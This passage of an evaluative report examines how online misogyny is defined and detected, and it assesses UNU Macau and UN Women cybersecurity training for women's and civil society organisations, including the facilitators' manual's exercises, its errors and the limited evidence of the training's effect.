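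The developer could lower the cut-off. If the program then flagged 200 posts and caught 85 of the 100, recall would rise to 85%, but 115 of the flags would be false alarms and precision would fall to about 43%. Some of those false alarms would probably be posts by campaigners quoting abuse to expose it.

Misogynistic posts may also be much rarer on a real platform than in a test set. If they made up 1,000 posts in a million, and the program made errors at the original rates under the broad definition, it would catch 580 of them and wrongly flag about 13,300 harmless posts. Only about 4% of the posts it flagged would be misogynistic.

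Even with a perfect definition, a program that judges posts one at a time could miss harmful ones. Social scientists find that the harm often builds up through repetition, and each of the fifty replies to the candidate might look harmless alone. To catch them, a platform would have to consider together all the posts one person receives in an evening.

### How far the misogyny brief can be trusted

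Mangurkar and Stuart searched for work published between 2015 and 2025, and Mangurkar selected 21 papers. The brief lists 14 as social science, six as computer science and one as interdisciplinary. These papers are enough to show that the two fields define misogyny differently, but not how common each definition is. Mangurkar and Stuart say the list is not exhaustive.

The brief reports that detection programs do worse on subtle abuse, on platforms they were not trained for, on languages other than English, and on abuse that combines gender with race, religion, sexuality or disability. The language problem matters most for the institute's partners, since a women's group in Thailand or Viet Nam may get little help from a program trained on English posts. The brief gives no error rates, and five of its six computer science papers appeared before the end of 2021. Current language models handle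 irony and smaller languages far better than the programs of that time, so the list should not be applied to them without testing.

The brief reviews definitions and takes its figures on how common misogyny is from surveys by others. Its statement that 73% of young people have witnessed misogyny online, for example, comes from polling by Amnesty International UK.

Mangurkar and Stuart want the two fields to develop a shared framework with four elements: a post's content, target, function and context. They think regulators need this, and cite a 2024 EU directive on violence against women that member states must write into law by June 2027. A regulator cannot check whether a platform has reduced something that nobody has defined. But one definition will not suit every purpose. A criminal court needs a narrow offence that people can recognise before they commit it, while a researcher measuring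 why women leave a platform also needs to count the fifty replies. The framework could serve both purposes because its users could combine the elements differently for each task.

### AI-assisted attacks since the survey

The institute finished its survey fieldwork in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. Attackers have since gained much better tools, so the survey's figures on how often threats occur may be a poor guide to 2026.

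AI also makes some attacks cheaper, which matters especially to small organisations. Criminals once had no reason to spend an afternoon targeting a charity with little money, but they can now use software to write to its staff in Thai or Vietnamese at almost no cost.

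## Training for civil society and the evidence of its effect

Few small organisations employ anyone who can deal with cyberattacks, so the institute has tried to train their managers and ordinary staff, first in Macau and then in South-East Asia. The results the organisers have published are mostly attendance figures and praise.

### Macau

Thinyane's team surveyed and interviewed staff at social care and community organisations in Macau. According to UNU Macau, these organisations regularly had trouble with mismanaged passwords, failing hardware, phishing and malicious software. They knew that cyber resilience mattered, but few had security policies or procedures. The institute's summary gives no sample size or percentages, so it is unclear what proportion "few" represents. The list of problems is still useful because it includes hardware failure, which can happen without an attack, and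 even a small charity can afford to back up its files.

In its advice to charities, United Nations University's *Enhancing the Cyber Resilience of Civil Society Organisations* treats the missing policies as a sign that senior managers had limited ability to manage the risk. The organisations may also have lacked money. Un and Thinyane (2021), in *Leave No One Behind*, write that funders and the public press civil society organisations to concentrate on their mission, which leaves little for security. A workshop cannot fix a lack of money, and the university also advised organisations to include security costs in their grant applications.

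The institute held its first workshop on 1 December 2020, for more than 45 managers and directors. This was before it published the study assessing the need for training, which came out around the end of August 2021, according to Tang's *Local groups lack cybersecurity resilience* (2021). Starting with managers made sense because they control budgets and write the rules. Christine and Un describe sessions on running IT in a service organisation, recent incidents in Macau, and the territory's data protection and cybersecurity laws. In another session, managers assessed the risks to their own organisations. UNU Macau (2020) announced further workshops in 2021 for IT support staff and for all other personnel.

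### From a Bangkok pilot to two manuals

In South-East Asia, Stuart's team began with research, then took preliminary findings from its survey and interviews to a workshop in Bangkok on 26–29 September 2023. More than 20 representatives of women's organisations and digital rights groups from seven countries attended, according to *Women’s civil society and digital rights groups shape South-East Asian digital security* (Albahri, 2023). They reviewed draft e-learning modules, discussed the findings and drew up a joint roadmap for women's safety online. Some belonged to a civil society network that UN Women itself facilitates. Although participants could judge whether an example was realistic, they did not represent organisations that had never heard of the project.

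A course for trainers took place in Bangkok on 27–28 March, probably in 2024. UNU Macau's *Training of Trainers to Enhance Digital Security and Cyber Resilience* gives no year, but the e-learning modules were due out in early 2024. Training trainers can spread a course quickly. If 20 trainers each taught one group of 20, they would reach 400 people, though the quality would depend on trainers whom the institute no longer supervised.

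UN Women now offers four free e-learning modules, with a certificate for those who finish. Its page *Promoting Women’s Peace and Security in the Digital World* lists an introduction to cybersecurity, an introduction to AI, and modules on cyber resilience for defenders and on disinformation. According to the page, materials are available in multiple languages, which it does not name.

The cybersecurity manual for trainers came out in July 2024. UNU Macau publicised it in June 2025, together with a manual on AI, in *New UN Training Manuals to Build Capacity in AI and Cybersecurity*. The AI manual builds on the 2024 report about AI, peace and conflict. Its learning objectives are to understand what AI is, how gender affects its use, how it applies to peace and conflict, how it can support peace efforts, and what the main policy questions are. These objectives all concern knowledge, and none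 covers what to do about an AI-written phishing message or a fake intimate image.

### Inside the cybersecurity manual

UN Women's *Facilitators’ Manual* (2024) is 76 pages long and sets out a two-day course for 15 to 25 people. Stuart compiled it and Thinyane wrote the content. The four modules each have two 80-minute sessions, making 640 minutes in all. The last column of the table shows the total time in which participants check their own settings and accounts or take a phishing quiz.

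| Module | Sessions | Minutes of practice |
|---|---|---:|
| 1. Cybersecurity and the Women, Peace and Security agenda | The agenda in the digital world; gender and cybersecurity | 0 |
| 2. Foundations for cybersecurity management | Resources, threats and attackers; harms and risk management | 0 |
| 3. Securing your data | Access and privacy settings; encryption and backup | 40 |
| 4. Being secure online | Passwords and accounts; browsing and messaging | 45 |

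Trainers can drop or rearrange modules to suit a group. They need no technical background, which makes them easier to find, especially outside capital cities. But a trainer who learned the subject from the manual is unlikely to notice its mistakes.

A few of those mistakes could put people at risk. The notes on safe browsing describe HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, as confirmation that a website is authentic. HTTPS shows only that the connection is encrypted and leads to the address in the browser's bar, so a thief can also use it at a fake address. The manual also lists Telegram among apps with end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company from reading a message. When the manual came out, Telegram applied this only to chats that users had chosen to start as secret ones. The manual lists "language errors" among the signs of phishing, though an AI-written message may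 contain none.

### One exercise, step by step

In the longest exercise, which takes 45 minutes, small groups learn to decide which risks to deal with first. For example, four employees of a women's organisation with a telephone helpline could do it together.

The participants first list the digital assets they use in their work, then choose the client files, the shared email account and the organisation's Facebook page as the three most important. They write up to ten risks to these assets, each on a separate card. Three of the cards read "abusive comments on the page", "someone steals the email password" and "we lose the only copy of the files".

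Next they rate each card for likelihood and impact, and look up the combination in a printed matrix that grades risks from low to extreme. They rate abusive comments as certain but minor, a stolen password as likely and major, and the loss of the files as unlikely but severe. All three come out as "high", so the group has to decide which to address first. It might start with the files because copying them takes only an afternoon.

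Finally, they plan how to respond to each risk. They can make it less likely, such as by requiring a second login step in case a password is stolen, or limit the harm, such as by backing up files. They present the plan to the other groups, whose job is to challenge its assumptions.

The exercise makes people compare different kinds of problems and rank them, which a lecture on threats does not. But its materials need correcting. The instructions list five grades of likelihood, while the matrix has only four rows. A group that rates the stolen password as "possible" will find no row for it, and the rows on either side give different results, "high" and "medium". The rows for "unlikely" and "rare" are identical, so choosing between them doesn't change the result.

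A bigger problem is the narrow starting point. The instructions give devices, software and systems as examples of assets, although an earlier session also counts reputation and relationships. A group that follows the examples might never write a card about harassment, or about the women whose names are in the files. The institute had criticised conventional cybersecurity for the same narrowness.

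The exercise also allows little time. If five groups each present for five minutes, they have 20 minutes left for everything else. The manual describes risk management as a cycle whose last step is to check whether the measures are working, but the exercise stops before that step.

### Does the course teach what people lacked?

According to the 2024 survey report, respondents were already well aware of cyber threats. They were least confident in solving technical problems and managing their digital footprint, the traces a person leaves online. Interviewees said habits were harder to change than knowledge.

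Much of the first day covers what women's organisations and defenders already know. In one half-hour activity, groups match 26 threats to their definitions, although a note to trainers in the same session describes such participants as "very aware and knowledgeable" about many threats. The sessions on gender and the Women, Peace and Security agenda may help participants argue in policy meetings for their own safety, but they don't teach them how to secure their accounts.

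The course does better on the digital footprint. In one exercise, Android and iPhone users form separate groups and check what their social media, email, map, video and game apps have permission to use. They then switch off any permission an app does not need, such as a game's access to their contacts. In a later session, they check where their social media accounts are logged in and whether their email addresses appear in known data breaches. Both exercises can lead to a change during the course, so they do not depend on a new habit. However, a footprint also includes what other people have posted, and no exercise has a defender search for her own name and ask a website to remove her home address.

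The training offers less practice with technical problems. UN Women states in the manual that technical skill development is not the focus. One session is meant to build data recovery skills and teaches the "3-2-1" rule, which means keeping three copies of data, with two on different media and one at another site. But participants do not restore a file, and the instructions suggest that trainers only explain how to run a backup. Trainers also explain password managers and two-step login and ask who uses them, but the timetable includes no time for setting them up.

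Participants spend 85 of the 640 minutes, or about 13%, on practical work with settings, accounts and phishing messages. Trainers could raise that share without writing a new course by replacing the matching game with half an hour in which everyone turns on a second login step for their email. This would probably protect more people than the game does.

Trainers can make such changes if they first find out what a group knows, as the manual encourages. Cyber-Women's *Holistic digital security training curriculum for women human rights defenders* also includes an assessment before training. It offers separate three-day workshops for introductory, intermediate and advanced groups, so an experienced defender could start with harder material instead of spending a day on definitions.

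### What the organisers have measured

Training can attract participants, satisfy them, teach them something, change their behaviour or reduce the harm they suffer, but achieving one of these does not guarantee the next. For example, a participant may enjoy a session on backups and remember the 3-2-1 rule for a year without ever backing up their files.

The organisers have reported attendance for the first Macau workshop and the Bangkok pilot, and have published favourable comments on the pilot. Ha Thanh Huyen of the Viet Nam Women Entrepreneurs Council called the modules "very useful" and said the organisation could use them for its own training. UNU Macau reported that Stuart called the workshop "a resounding success". These comments come from the organisers' own news articles, which are unlikely to include criticism.

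Neither those articles nor UN Women's page on the training materials reports test scores, changes in behaviour or a fall in incidents. UN Women or the Australian government may have an evaluation that these sources do not mention.

The manual sensibly recommends evaluating training by collecting feedback, testing knowledge, holding a discussion after the course and finding out which measures participants have adopted at work. Sessions often end with each person giving one word for how they feel and one thing they learned, which mostly shows how participants feel at the time. None of these methods includes a comparison group. If half the participants turn on two-step login within six months, some might have done so anyway because their email provider began to require it.

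### A test the institute could run

A waiting list would provide the comparison without denying anyone the course. If 60 organisations applied, the institute could choose 30 at random to take the course immediately and offer it to the other 30 six months later. It should assign whole organisations rather than individual employees, because a trained employee is likely to pass on advice to colleagues.

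Someone who does not teach the course would visit all 60 organisations before it starts and again six months later. The visitor would count how many work accounts have a second login step and ask staff to restore a deleted test file. With the director's permission, the visitor could also send harmless phishing messages and record who reports them and who clicks. The visitor should keep no client data and should store the results under code numbers.

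A test of sixty organisations would probably detect a large improvement but miss a small one. If 40% of untrained organisations and 75% of trained ones could restore the file, it would detect the difference about four times in five.

Showing that training reduced harm would be much harder. If one organisation in ten lost an account every six months and training halved that rate, researchers would need roughly 430 organisations in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference. Reported incidents might rise after a good course, because staff would recognise more of them. A trial that measured behaviour would be affordable and would show whether a larger study was worth the money.

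### The case for training now, and who else is responsible

Organisations can back up their files without waiting for such a trial. A backup limits the damage from a broken laptop, and a second login step often stops a thief who has only the password. It is still uncertain whether a two-day course gets people to adopt these measures and keep using them.

In 2026, lack of cybersecurity expertise was the second most significant obstacle to resilience for non-governmental organisations, at 51%, according to the World Economic Forum's *Closing the cyber equity gap* (2026). Un and Thinyane found that most assistance to civil society went to emergency response, analysis and advocacy, while long-term training was rare. The training materials are free, but a course for 25 people takes up 50 working days that they would otherwise spend on clients or campaigns, which is another reason to leave out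 material they already know.

Training can also make people responsible for stopping the attacks against them. The manual advises people facing online abuse to avoid engaging with abusers, block them, disconnect if necessary, and seek help, including from the police. This advice may protect a defender's health, but disconnecting can also give her abusers what they want. Córdova-Páez's findings in the Philippines show why a defender might not want to call the police.

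The institute's researchers have made part of this objection themselves. In a November 2021 article for Devex, an international development news site, they wrote that technology companies had not responded adequately to civil society's reports of incidents, and that most national emergency response teams helped only the operators of critical infrastructure. They still recommended basic training, because outside help "can only go so far". They also found that many organisations did not know what help was available. Trainers could quickly address this by giving out the contact details of Access Now's Digital Security Helpline for civil society, which the manual does not mention.

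The objection is stronger for some threats than for others. Nobody else is likely to back up a charity's files, so it is fair to teach its staff to do so. But platforms control the accounts and recommendation systems that spread harassment, and better passwords will not stop strangers from posting abuse. Spyware is often beyond the victim's control too. In one of the manual's case studies, Pegasus spyware infected the phones of 30 people in a South-East Asian country, 24 of them activists, in 2020 and 2021. They learned of it from an alert on their iPhones.
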